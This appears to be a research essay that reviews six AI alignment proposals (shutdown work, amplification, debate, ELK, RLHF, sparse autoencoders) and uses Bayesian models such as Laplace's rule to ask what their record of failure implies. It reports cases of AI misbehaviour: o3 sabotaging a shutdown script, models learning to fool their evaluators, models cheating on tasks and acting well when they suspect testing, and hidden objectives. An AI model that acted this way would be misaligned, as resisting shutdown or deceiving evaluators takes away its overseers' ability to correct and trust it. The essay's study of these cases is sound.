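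Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a reason not to treat MIRI's theoretical work as a failed product. In *What just happened?* (2026), he recalls that Soares said in 2015 that the work was guided by asking what people still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. Answers might have clarified the problem without producing a usable method. Ngo now thinks the mathematical study of agents is making important progress and could help align neural networks.

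Other researchers have kept working on shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long one, and he and his colleagues have trained small agents to behave this way in simple grid worlds. The problem is no longer purely theoretical. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, and the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. MIRI's own search belongs under "stalled" because its formulas had flaws, but nobody has shown that a suitable agent is impossible.

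### Amplification and debate

By about 2018, several researchers were working on how people could supervise a system whose answers they couldn't check, a problem now called scalable oversight. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, and Jan Leike proposed recursive reward modelling. Ngo calls the three "maybe-probably-equivalent", so it is unclear how many proposals to count.

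Iterated amplification starts with a person and a weak AI assistant. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the assistant, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer in one step, and each new model becomes the assistant for the next round. Christiano hoped that if it is safe to imitate a careful person with helpers, the system could grow much more capable without becoming less trustworthy.

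In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard problem into easier ones that a model helps to answer. They used five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and had a simple program stand in for the person. The models learned to solve the problems without seeing the correct answers to the hard versions. In 2021 OpenAI researchers used a similar method to summarise whole books, by summarising passages and then combining those into shorter summaries. About 5% of the results were as good as summaries written by people. A nonprofit called Ought ran experiments in which people tried to solve problems while each saw only a small piece, and later turned to building a research assistant.

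Yudkowsky objects that the method hides the hard part of alignment in the interactions between the assistants, and Ngo broadly agrees. Even if each assistant is harmless, together they might not be. Ordinary mistakes can also add up. If every question is split into ten, four times over, the last split produces 10,000 questions. An error rate of one in a thousand then puts about ten wrong answers into the calculation, so the method needs some way to catch them.

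Christiano's amplification proposal stalled without being refuted. According to Ngo, the engineering that followed soon had little to do with the theory. Christiano's case had rested on the safety of imitation, but in its papers his team at OpenAI added reinforcement learning because it worked better. Ngo knows of only two later attempts at more principled work on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went very far. The effort was also small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team when the company had about 400 people. A supporter of Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky could fairly say that few people had tried amplification.

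In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner, on the theory that defending a lie should be harder than exposing one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported this in 2018 with a result from complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short, easy steps could reach the right answer to any question in a class called PSPACE, which most experts believe contains questions far beyond what the judge could settle alone. The debaters narrow a large disagreement to one small claim that the judge can check. In a toy experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw only six of them, and debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59% to 89%.

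Trials of debate with people exposed a gap in the theory, which had assumed that the honest debater could find the flaw in a false argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments so long and tangled that the honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the faulty step. Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a fix in 2025, with a proof that it works under certain conditions.

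The experimental results on debate are mixed. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate raised people's accuracy from 60% to 88% on questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The same year, a Google DeepMind team found that debate's advantage over a judge answering alone was much less consistent when there was no hidden text. The proposal was meant for debaters far cleverer than the judge, and letting them read a text the judge can't see doesn't reproduce that gap, so debate counts as untested. Ngo calls it the only approach to scalable oversight with substantive theoretical results, though he hasn't evaluated the theory in detail and nothing he has seen strikes him as a significant insight.

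### A contest with 197 entries

Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which in December 2021 published a report on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the system may have worked out that the diamond is gone even though the camera still shows one. The aim is to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions using what the system knows.

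The obvious method, training the reporter on cases where people know the right answer, cannot distinguish a reporter that passes on the system's information from one that predicts what a person looking at the camera would say. Both would answer every training case correctly. They differ only when people are wrong, which is when developers need the reporter.

ARC ran a contest in January and February 2022, offering up to $50,000 for a proposal. It received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No entry solved the problem. ARC judged each entry by trying to describe a possible situation, however contrived, in which the method would produce the wrong kind of reporter. It gave prizes for promising ideas that still had such counterexamples.

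This is a severe test, since a method could fail it and still work on every model anyone builds. More practical tests have had better results. Researchers led by Alex Mallen at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then looked for the correct answers in the models' internal activity. Their best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to develop it. These results are encouraging, but nothing in the training rewarded the models for hiding the correct answers from such methods.

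ARC showed that none of the contest entries fully solved the problem, which remained open. It then moved on to "heuristic arguments", an attempt to explain a network's behaviour formally enough to predict when it will misbehave. Ngo treats this as a separate line of work by default, but says something important in it may have grown out of amplification.

### Learning from human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has had the greatest practical success of the six. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. The person made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

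The comparisons train a second model, called a reward model, that gives every output a score *r*. The scores have to fit the choices people made, according to the formula

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the main model to produce high-scoring outputs. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. DeepMind and Anthropic built similar assistants, and some form of training on ratings is now standard.

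An early experiment with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) showed that the method can train a model to fool its evaluators. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping it. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found something similar in language models. They gave people a few minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long texts, and short computer programs the models had written. RLHF made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

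RLHF's inventors expected this weakness and justified the work as a step toward amplification or debate. Ngo says that "this next thing never came". In his account, Anthropic instead had AI systems do more and more of the judging, starting with its *Constitutional AI* paper, in which a model rates answers against written principles.

RLHF counts as an absorbed proposal. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends the order in which researchers tried alignment methods. In a reply to Ngo, he says that if they had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debate was helping or only the human labels were.

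### Sparse autoencoders

The remaining proposal comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the activity of the first as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers train it to minimise

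reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the dictionary entries

The first term keeps the rewritten version accurate, the second keeps most entries at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Many of the entries, which researchers call features, match ideas that people recognise. The larger hope was that overseers could eventually read all of a model's reasoning, including any plan to deceive them.

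In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on its Claude 3 Sonnet model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This showed that the features affect behaviour, but not that the dictionary was complete or better than simpler tools.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of the second point in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message that the detectors had not seen before. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activity, did almost perfectly even on unfamiliar messages. A single sparse autoencoder feature did badly. About twenty features together did well on familiar messages but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had hoped they would outperform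 the probe. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Neel Nanda, the team's leader, argued later that year that interpretability was unlikely to make AI safe by itself. He moved the group toward practical safety problems, using whatever tools worked, including simple ones, and described this as giving up a low chance of an enormous success for a high chance of a moderate one. The negative result deserves some trust because it came from people who had worked hard on the method and released hundreds of these dictionaries for others to use.

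That was only one task, however. Also in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. Sparse autoencoders count as absorbed because researchers use them to investigate models, though few now expect them to reveal everything a model is thinking.

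### Adding up the scores

| Proposal | What it promised | What people found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's shutdown work | An agent with no reason to resist being switched off | Flaws in each formula, but no proof that the aim is impossible | Stalled |
| Iterated amplification | Sound answers to questions too hard for people to judge | Success on toy problems, after which researchers moved on | Stalled |
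| Debate | Honest answers that win before a weaker judge | Clear gains mainly when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks | Untested |
| ELK contest entries | A reporter that passes on what a model knows | A counterexample to every entry | Refuted |
| RLHF | Training toward goals that people can't write down | Wide use, but also more convincing mistakes | Absorbed |
| Sparse autoencoders | A readable dictionary of a model's concepts | Some use in investigations, but worse than simple probes on one important test | Absorbed |

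By the strictest standard all six proposals failed, since none has solved alignment. But the table lists only one as refuted, and two are methods that people use. The refutation rate also depends on what counts as a proposal. It is one in six if the contest counts as a single proposal, and about 98% (197 of 202) if each entry counts separately.

Those most pessimistic about the record usually have a different complaint, that the field stopped trying to solve the problem. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets modest results, so he continues and funders keep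 paying him. After many such cases, most of the people left are working on easier problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Wentworth's essay plausibly explains how a field could drift, but it doesn't show that alignment has drifted, because he takes that as given and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also acknowledges that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. A critical reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of problems that people can make progress on.

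In Ngo's more detailed account, researchers at the leading companies came to accept almost any argument that a piece of work would do some good on balance, and standards fell until building better products counted as "alignment research". For example, some people justified WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the web, as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A researcher who was on the team at about that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

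Ngo argues that people who set out to advance alignment ahead of capabilities did the reverse, and shouldn't be trusted with great power. He doesn't say he is confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) replies that one must first ask whether enough people shared the right aims for a different strategy to have worked. Neither point settles whether RLHF or debate is a good method, because a technique can do what it was designed to do and still have harmful effects, and Ngo's retrospective is mostly about the effects.

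A comment under *The Field of AI Alignment* makes a stronger objection to the claim that the field has lost its way. Older researchers in language and vision used to insist that neural networks learned only surface patterns and missed what mattered about the subject. They could have accused their younger colleagues, wrongly, of working on easy problems instead of the real ones. This is a reason to be cautious about declaring that a field has abandoned its real problem. But the younger researchers had tests that measured roughly what people wanted, and their systems visibly improved on them, while alignment has no such test for systems that can outwit the people testing them.

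Marks thinks the pessimists overlook real gains. He says present models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They reason in text that people can monitor, and they can help with tasks whose results can't be scored automatically, including some safety work. Marks concedes that alignment work has made AI more valuable commercially, but he wants a careful assessment of the benefits before he accepts that the work made things worse. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of this to luck.

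The Alignment Forum contributor who compared alignment with steam engines and Apollo reached a similar mixture of hope and caution after reviewing the worries in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Some no longer seemed to apply. For example, people once feared they would have to write out human values in full, but language models learn a good deal about them from text. Other changes looked like luck. In one study of models that cheated on their tasks, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while a monitor that saw only their actions caught 60%.

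The contributor counted a third group as hard-won progress. In February 2025 researchers reported that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, could make it malicious in general. By June several teams had traced this to something like an evil character inside the model and found ways to reverse it. They worked quickly, though they started from a fault that was easy to see once somebody had produced it.

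Hardly any of these gains came from the six proposals working as promised. The most useful gains, such as reasoning that people can read, came largely from the way companies happened to build language models. The situation can therefore improve even if the proposals have a poor record, and a person can accept both Ngo's history and much of Marks's list. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) combines the two views, arguing that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept pace with the stakes.

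### Good behaviour by weaker models

The optimists' best evidence is that today's models mostly behave well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses it to argue formally that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. It claims, among other things, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This is also an argument from a track record, but it uses past successes to predict another success.

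METR, the evaluation group Barnes founded, examined the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

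If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, there will be none whether or not it is aligned. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the absence of catastrophe should not make anyone more confident that the training worked. Smaller incidents are more informative, because a misaligned model of modest ability could still lie or sabotage its work. But a model that can tell when people are testing it may behave well for that reason, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

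Safety that comes from limited capability also shrinks as capability grows. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, noted that the company had raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If so, METR's main reason for reassurance is weakening, and the good record to date can't replace it.

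The same reasoning limits what a pessimist can conclude from present failures. If a weak model misbehaves, developers can often find out why and fix it, as they did with the malicious models of 2025. Such a failure is evidence against the method only if the fix would stop working on a more capable system.

### What distorts the count

Some failed attempts are never published. MIRI kept its work from 2017 onwards largely private, and the two attempts at OpenAI that Ngo mentions are known mainly because he mentioned them. Wentworth's Alice would leave no record, since few people write a paper saying that they thought about a problem for three months and got nowhere. Companies also have reasons to prefer good news. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalls, in a comment on Ngo's essay, that from 2018 the aim was to earn either positive attention or none. When the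 safety team was later able to publish more, what it published mostly suited this aim.

Unpublished failures make the published record look too good, but some successes go unpublished too. Marks says he publishes less than he used to because some of his team's work applies obvious techniques to Anthropic's own training system, some would reveal proprietary details, and some would help competitors. Other researchers withhold work because they fear speeding up AI. A member of a Prague research group says that in early 2023 the group discussed ways to make language models better at acting as agents, decided not to write them up, and got "zero credit for steps not taken". Nobody knows how far these omissions cancel out, so the record can't support a precise success rate for alignment research.

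Ideas also get new names. Ngo suspects that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling may be one idea, in which case they should be one entry in the record, not three. The AI raters of *Constitutional AI* could be a new proposal, to be scored separately from RLHF, or the same proposal with cheaper labour, in which case RLHF's record applies to them. Critics can lengthen the list of failures by counting every variant, and inventors can keep a proposal off the list by renaming it, so both should have to say which part of the method has changed and whether the earlier one failed because of that part. For AI raters, this means asking whether the AI can spot the convincing mistakes that got past Wen's human judges.

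The standard of success has also moved, in both directions. Soares complained in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that companies were passing off models as aligned because they no longer said bad words, which is a superficial property. Ngo makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's first paper, which aimed at an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. RLHF is close to a triumph by that standard, but it is at most a beginning by the older one, which requires a system to remain safe when it is more capable than its overseers.

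Optimists can reply that pessimists demand more whenever someone meets their standard. Getting a machine to understand what people value once looked like a large part of the problem. Now that language models understand human values fairly well, pessimists say the hard part is getting a machine to care about them. This charge is unfair to the many pessimists, including Yudkowsky, who had long said that an AI could understand human values without sharing them, but it is fairer to anyone who used to present understanding as the main obstacle.

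People disagree even about who is working on alignment. The post *PSA* complains that almost nobody is. One commenter replies that many researchers now study how to detect misalignment because they expect better examples of it to make it easier to correct. The commenter thinks it reasonable to distinguish this work from direct attempts to align a system, but unnecessarily confrontational to say that these researchers aren't working on alignment. Counting them makes the field look larger and more successful, while excluding them makes it look as though most people have given up.

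A partial remedy is to set the standard before the results are in. Ngo proposes that people state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and later say either that a belief proved false or that their reasons have changed. He gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective on RLHF, but finds it too defensive to be a neutral evaluation. He says almost no other influential figures in the field have written retrospectives.

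## Turning a run of failures into a probability

People who agreed that ten past proposals had all failed could still disagree about the eleventh. One might say that the failures are irrelevant to it, another that they halve its chances, and a third that they almost rule it out. All three could be doing the arithmetic correctly, because the answer depends on why they think the earlier attempts failed.

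### A known success rate

Past failures don't change the chance that the next attempt will succeed if people already know the success rate and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. A fair ten-sided die has a 10% chance of landing on ten, even after ten misses in a row. Such a run isn't surprising, since its probability is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Some research resembles rolling a die, in that the chance of success is roughly known in advance. Drug companies test thousands of compounds at a time against a biological target, and a company with long records of such tests knows roughly how often a compound works, so another ten failures won't change its estimate. Alignment researchers have no such rate, because they have no successes from which to calculate one. Anyone who keeps giving each new proposal a one-in-ten chance, however many fail, is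 assuming that the success rate is already known, as it is for a die.

### An unknown success rate

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, worked out what to expect when nobody knows the rate. He started by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then weighted each one by how well it fits the record. A rate of 50% would produce 20 failures in a row about once in a million times, whereas a rate of 1% would do so 82% of the time. So after 20 failures, low rates are much more believable than high ones. Averaging over all the rates with these weights gives Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes,

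probability that the next attempt succeeds = 1 / (*n* + 2)

After ten failures, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/12, or about 8%. This is the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The estimate keeps falling as failures accumulate but never reaches zero, so later evidence can always raise it.

Zabell (1989) traces the long dispute among philosophers and statisticians over the rule up to Bruno de Finetti, who showed that people can reason this way without believing in a fixed hidden rate. They only need to think that the order of successes and failures carries no information. That is still a lot to assume about research, because it would mean that a failure in 2012 counts exactly as much as one in 2026 and that nobody learned anything useful in between.

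In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried using Laplace's rule to estimate when somebody would build AGI, and rejected it. His main objection is that it gives the very first attempt a 50% chance of success. If each year of research counts as an attempt, the scientists who met at Dartmouth in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. We know before any attempt that ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly, but Laplace's rule lowers the probability only after failures are observed.

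Davidson's generalisation lets the forecaster choose the starting point. If *f* is the probability that the first attempt succeeds, then after *n* failures

probability that the next attempt succeeds = *v* / (*v*/*f* + *n*)

The number *v*, which Davidson calls "virtual successes", sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1. With *f* = 1/10 and *v* = 1, 20 failures lower the probability from 1/10 to 1/30. With *v* = 10, they lower it only to 1/12, and with *v* = 1/2 they lower it to 1/50. If *v* is enormous, failures hardly change the estimate, as with rolls of the ten-sided die. Davidson thinks that would be unreasonable for AGI. He considers 1 in 300 a fair starting estimate for each year, but thinks nobody should still believe it after 10,000 years of sustained failure. He prefers values of *v* between 1/2 and 1.

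The starting estimate *f* matters more. If it is 1/100 instead of 1/10, and *v* is still 1, 20 failures lower the probability only from 1% to 0.83%, because failures that were already expected provide little new information. Davidson concluded that six decades of failure weren't enough to justify a very low forecast for AGI, so such a forecast had to rest mainly on the belief that AGI was hard from the start.

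This is a problem for the most confident users of the track-record argument. Someone who started at a probability of 1/10 would need to see 990 failures before giving the next proposal a one in a thousand chance of working. Anyone who gives it that chance after ten or twenty failures must have started with a probability close to that, for reasons other than the record. Those might be good reasons, such as the technical arguments in Yudkowsky's list, but then the person needs to defend them instead of relying on the record.

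The record doesn't supply *f*, so the forecaster has to get it elsewhere. Davidson looked at four reference classes, including well-known mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build. The values and limits he drew from them for the yearly chance of AGI ranged from 1/3000 to 1/50. He calls all four arguments fairly weak. The reference class problem remains, but it now affects one number that people can state and argue about.

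### What counts as one attempt

Suppose *f* is 1/10 and *v* is 1. If five families of alignment proposals have failed, the next attempt has a 1/15 chance of success. If those families produced 50 papers and each paper counts as an attempt, the chance is 1/60. Counting the 197 entries in ARC's contest gives 1/207. A critic can apparently make the next proposal look four times less likely to succeed by counting papers instead of families, without finding any new failures.

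Davidson's other objection to Laplace's rule was that its result depends on how long a trial is. Counting years gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first decade, but counting months gives 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a simpler example. A region has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial calculates a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade. Her assistant treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, a little over half.

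The seismologist and the assistant disagree because they started from different assumptions. The seismologist gave the first decade an even chance of passing without an earthquake, while the assistant's rule gave it one chance in eleven. The same mistake arises with the 50 papers. If the first paper has a 10% chance of solving the problem and *v* is 1, the first ten papers together have a 53% chance, which is inconsistent with giving the first family of ten papers a 10% chance.

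Davidson addresses this by choosing *f* and the definition of an attempt together. If a family of ten papers should start with a 10% chance, each paper has to start at 1/91. After 50 failed papers, the next one has a chance of 1/141, and the next ten together have a chance of exactly 1/15, the same result as counting families. So the definition doesn't change the result once people adjust the starting estimate to fit it, and anyone who presents a long list of failures should be able to say what chance they would have given the first attempt on it.

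Sevilla and Erdil avoid the choice by measuring time continuously. If nobody has succeeded in *T* years, the chance that somebody succeeds in the next *t* years is *t* / (*T* + *t*). Counting alignment work from 2001, as in the comparison with steam engines, gives 25 years without success and a 5/30, or about 17%, chance of success in the next five. But Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula is too optimistic when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the period of observation is still short, as many people would say is the case for alignment.

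### Is research a series of trials?

A deeper objection is that research is unlike a series of attempts with the same chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, because too many things had to come first. Davidson discussed this objection at length in his reply to his reviewers Jeremy Strasser and Alan Hájek. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a sympathetic guide to the method, calls the constant chance of success a "somewhat dubious assumption".

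Davidson accepts that the assumption is false but doubts that it does much harm. A forecaster can start counting later, when success had become possible. A forecaster can also model research as a sequence of steps, so that the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises and then slowly declines. When Davidson simulated this, with the same chance of success over the first hundred years, the two models agreed to within a factor of two after about 50 years. By then, for all the forecaster knows, only one step may remain.

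That reply works only for a forecaster who has no idea how many parts are missing. Knowing that several are missing can change the answer enormously. Davidson's first calculation, using Laplace's rule and 64 years of failure, gave a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. If AGI needed three separate parts, and researchers had failed to find each one for 64 years, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The chance would still be 0.8% if researchers had already finished 997 other parts, because the model treats each part as unrelated to the rest. Many alignment proposals also need several unsolved parts, and multiplying the chances of solving each part can make any of these proposals look hopeless. But if one discovery would supply two of the parts, the product is far too low.

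Alignment also doesn't fit the model because researchers choose what to try next. Later attempts may be better than earlier ones because researchers avoid past mistakes, or worse because they tried the most promising ideas first. A count of failures doesn't show which effect is larger.

Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, set up a test of how much these objections matter in practice. He listed 206 open mathematical conjectures and used Laplace's rule to give each a chance of being settled based only on its age. For example, a conjecture that has been open for 98 years has a 1% chance of being settled in the next year. The rule predicted with 90% confidence that mathematicians would settle between 6 and 16 of the conjectures within three years and between 23 and 40 within ten. This is a good way to test a forecasting rule, but 206 conjectures are less evidence than they seem, because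 one new tool could help mathematicians with many of them at once and make the rule fail for that reason alone.

### An obstacle that may block every attempt

The track-record argument is strongest when a single obstacle may block every proposal of a certain type. In Davidson's example of the reasoning, God has tossed a coin to decide how a red button works. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a pop, and if it landed tails, the chance is only 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. After one silent press, the chance that the coin landed heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%.

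For alignment methods that rely on people to judge answers, the obstacle might be that human judgement has limits which none of them can get round. Suppose there is an even chance that such an obstacle exists. If it does, every proposal of this type fails. If it doesn't, each has an independent 20% chance of working. The first proposal therefore has a 10% chance. After ten failures,

probability that this type can work = (0.5 × 0.8^10) / (0.5 × 0.8^10 + 0.5) ≈ 10%

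and the next proposal has a fifth of that, or about 2%. Three people who all gave the first proposal a 10% chance can therefore reach very different conclusions from the same failures. In the table, *v* is 1 for the unknown rate.

| Failures so far | Next attempt, if the rate is known | If the rate is unknown | If one obstacle may block them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
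| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 10% | 1.7% | 0.0003% |

The last column falls so fast because each proposal is assumed to have a 20% chance of working if there is no obstacle. At that rate, ten failures in a row would be surprising without an obstacle, so an obstacle becomes the likely explanation. If the chance were only 2%, ten failures would be likely with or without an obstacle, and they would lower the next proposal's chance only from 1% to 0.9%.

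The same run of failures can therefore leave an early optimist more pessimistic than someone who expected slow progress. Davidson tried giving a 20% initial probability to AGI being impossible. Assuming a 1/300 chance of success in the first year of research if AGI was possible, 64 years of failure raised the probability of impossibility only to 23%. Assuming a 1/10 chance, they raised it to 67%, and the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 ended up lower than if the first-year chance had been 1/100. Similarly, people who thought that alignment would be easy if it was possible at all should find the record more discouraging than people who expected slow progress.

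Reading a new proposal also helps most under the obstacle model. Suppose that, after the ten failures, an eleventh proposal is meant to remove the obstacle. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, and that it would then have the usual 20% chance of working, its overall probability of working is about 11%, slightly higher than the first proposal's chance before any had failed. Even a 10% chance of removing the obstacle nearly doubles the probability, from 1.9% to 3.7%.

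### A bad idea or a hard problem

An obstacle that blocks every approach is an extreme case. Usually people wonder whether an approach failed because it was wrong or because the problem is hard and they gave up too soon. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) works out what a researcher should do in this position. The researcher can spend effort thinking of a new approach, which is either sound or flawed. A sound approach eventually works, though it takes longer on average if the problem is hard, while a flawed one never does.

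In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a sound approach produces breakthroughs twice as fast if the problem is easy. The researcher should work on the first approach for 1.06 units of time and, if there is no breakthrough, switch to a second for just as long. After the first failure, the probability that the problem is hard is 60%, and the first approach's chance of being sound has fallen to 41%. After the second failure, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 69%, and the first approach's chance of being sound rises to 43%, because a hard problem is now a likelier explanation for its failure. The researcher should then return to the first approach and divide her time between the two before looking for a third. If she knew the problem's difficulty from the start, she should never return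 to an approach she had left.

So when a new proposal fails, an old one can become slightly more likely to be sound. This matters most for stalled proposals such as iterated amplification. But Wu shows that the expected rate of breakthroughs from the old approach still falls, because the problem is probably harder than it seemed.

Wu also finds that the right time to give up depends on what "hard" means. If a hard problem is merely slow to solve, and the researcher was right to start, she should keep thinking of new approaches until she solves it. After working on the old ones long enough, she can be fairly sure that they were flawed, and failing with a flawed approach is not evidence about how hard the problem is. If "hard" means impossible, she should stop looking for new approaches after a certain number have failed. People who want more alignment proposals and people who want to stop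 making them may disagree partly about which kind of hard problem alignment is.

### An unknown amount of work

One can also stop counting attempts and measure effort. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered problems so unfamiliar that nobody knows even roughly how much work they need. In his simplified model, a problem has a fixed difficulty, and people solve it when they have put in that much work and not before. He suggests spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the difficulty is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 units of work as between 100 and 1,000. If *x* is the least work that could be enough and *y* the most, the chance of success by the time people have done *z* is

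ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

When people have worked on a problem for a while without success, they can rule out the levels of difficulty they have already covered and spread the probability over the rest. Suppose alignment could take up to 1,000 times the work done so far, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Then the chance that doubling the work will be enough is ln 2 / ln 1000, or about 10%.

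That 10% is the chance that everyone's work together would solve alignment in another 10,000 person-years, if researchers have done about 10,000 so far, the middle estimate from the comparison with steam engines. A single proposal that takes ten person-years adds only a thousandth to the total so far, and its chance of success is about one in 7,000. A good proposal may be a far better use of ten person-years than the average, but the model gives no way to identify which proposals are good.

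If doubling the work fails, the next doubling has a slightly better chance of success, about 11%, because less of the range is left. But it takes 20,000 person-years instead of 10,000, so each person-year adds less to the chance of success. This reasonably describes a field that is making progress but needs more work for each new result.

The 10% depends heavily on the upper limit. A limit of 100 times the work so far gives 15%, and a limit of a million times gives 5%. Cotton-Barratt also considers the Pareto distribution, which needs no upper limit but needs a number for how quickly the chances of extreme difficulty fall off. If that number is 1, doubling the work has a 50% chance of success, the same chance that Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives for the next 25 years after 25 without success. A commenter on the forum version, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, asked why anybody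 should expect difficulty to follow a Pareto distribution. Both calculations assume that enough work will solve the problem, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some problems are impossible. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is one of them should lower the 10% to 7%.

Cotton-Barratt's model describes a single problem that stays unsolved until the last piece is in place, more like P versus NP than steam-engine safety. Cotton-Barratt's companion essay covers research fields that contain many separate problems, which fits steam-engine safety better.

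### What old and new attempts have in common

In all these models, a failure is evidence about the next attempt only through an uncertain factor that both share, which may be a success rate, an obstacle, the difficulty of the problem or the total work required. Rolls of a die also share a success rate, but that rate is known, so a failed roll doesn't change the probability that the next one succeeds.

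A forecaster who can't choose between models can use several and adjust their weights as failures come in, as Davidson recommends. Suppose the three models in the table start with equal weight. The probability of ten failures is 55% under the model that allows for an obstacle, 47% under the one with an unknown success rate and 35% under the one with a known rate. After ten failures, the weights shift to about 40%, 34% and 25%, and the next proposal's probability of success is 5%.

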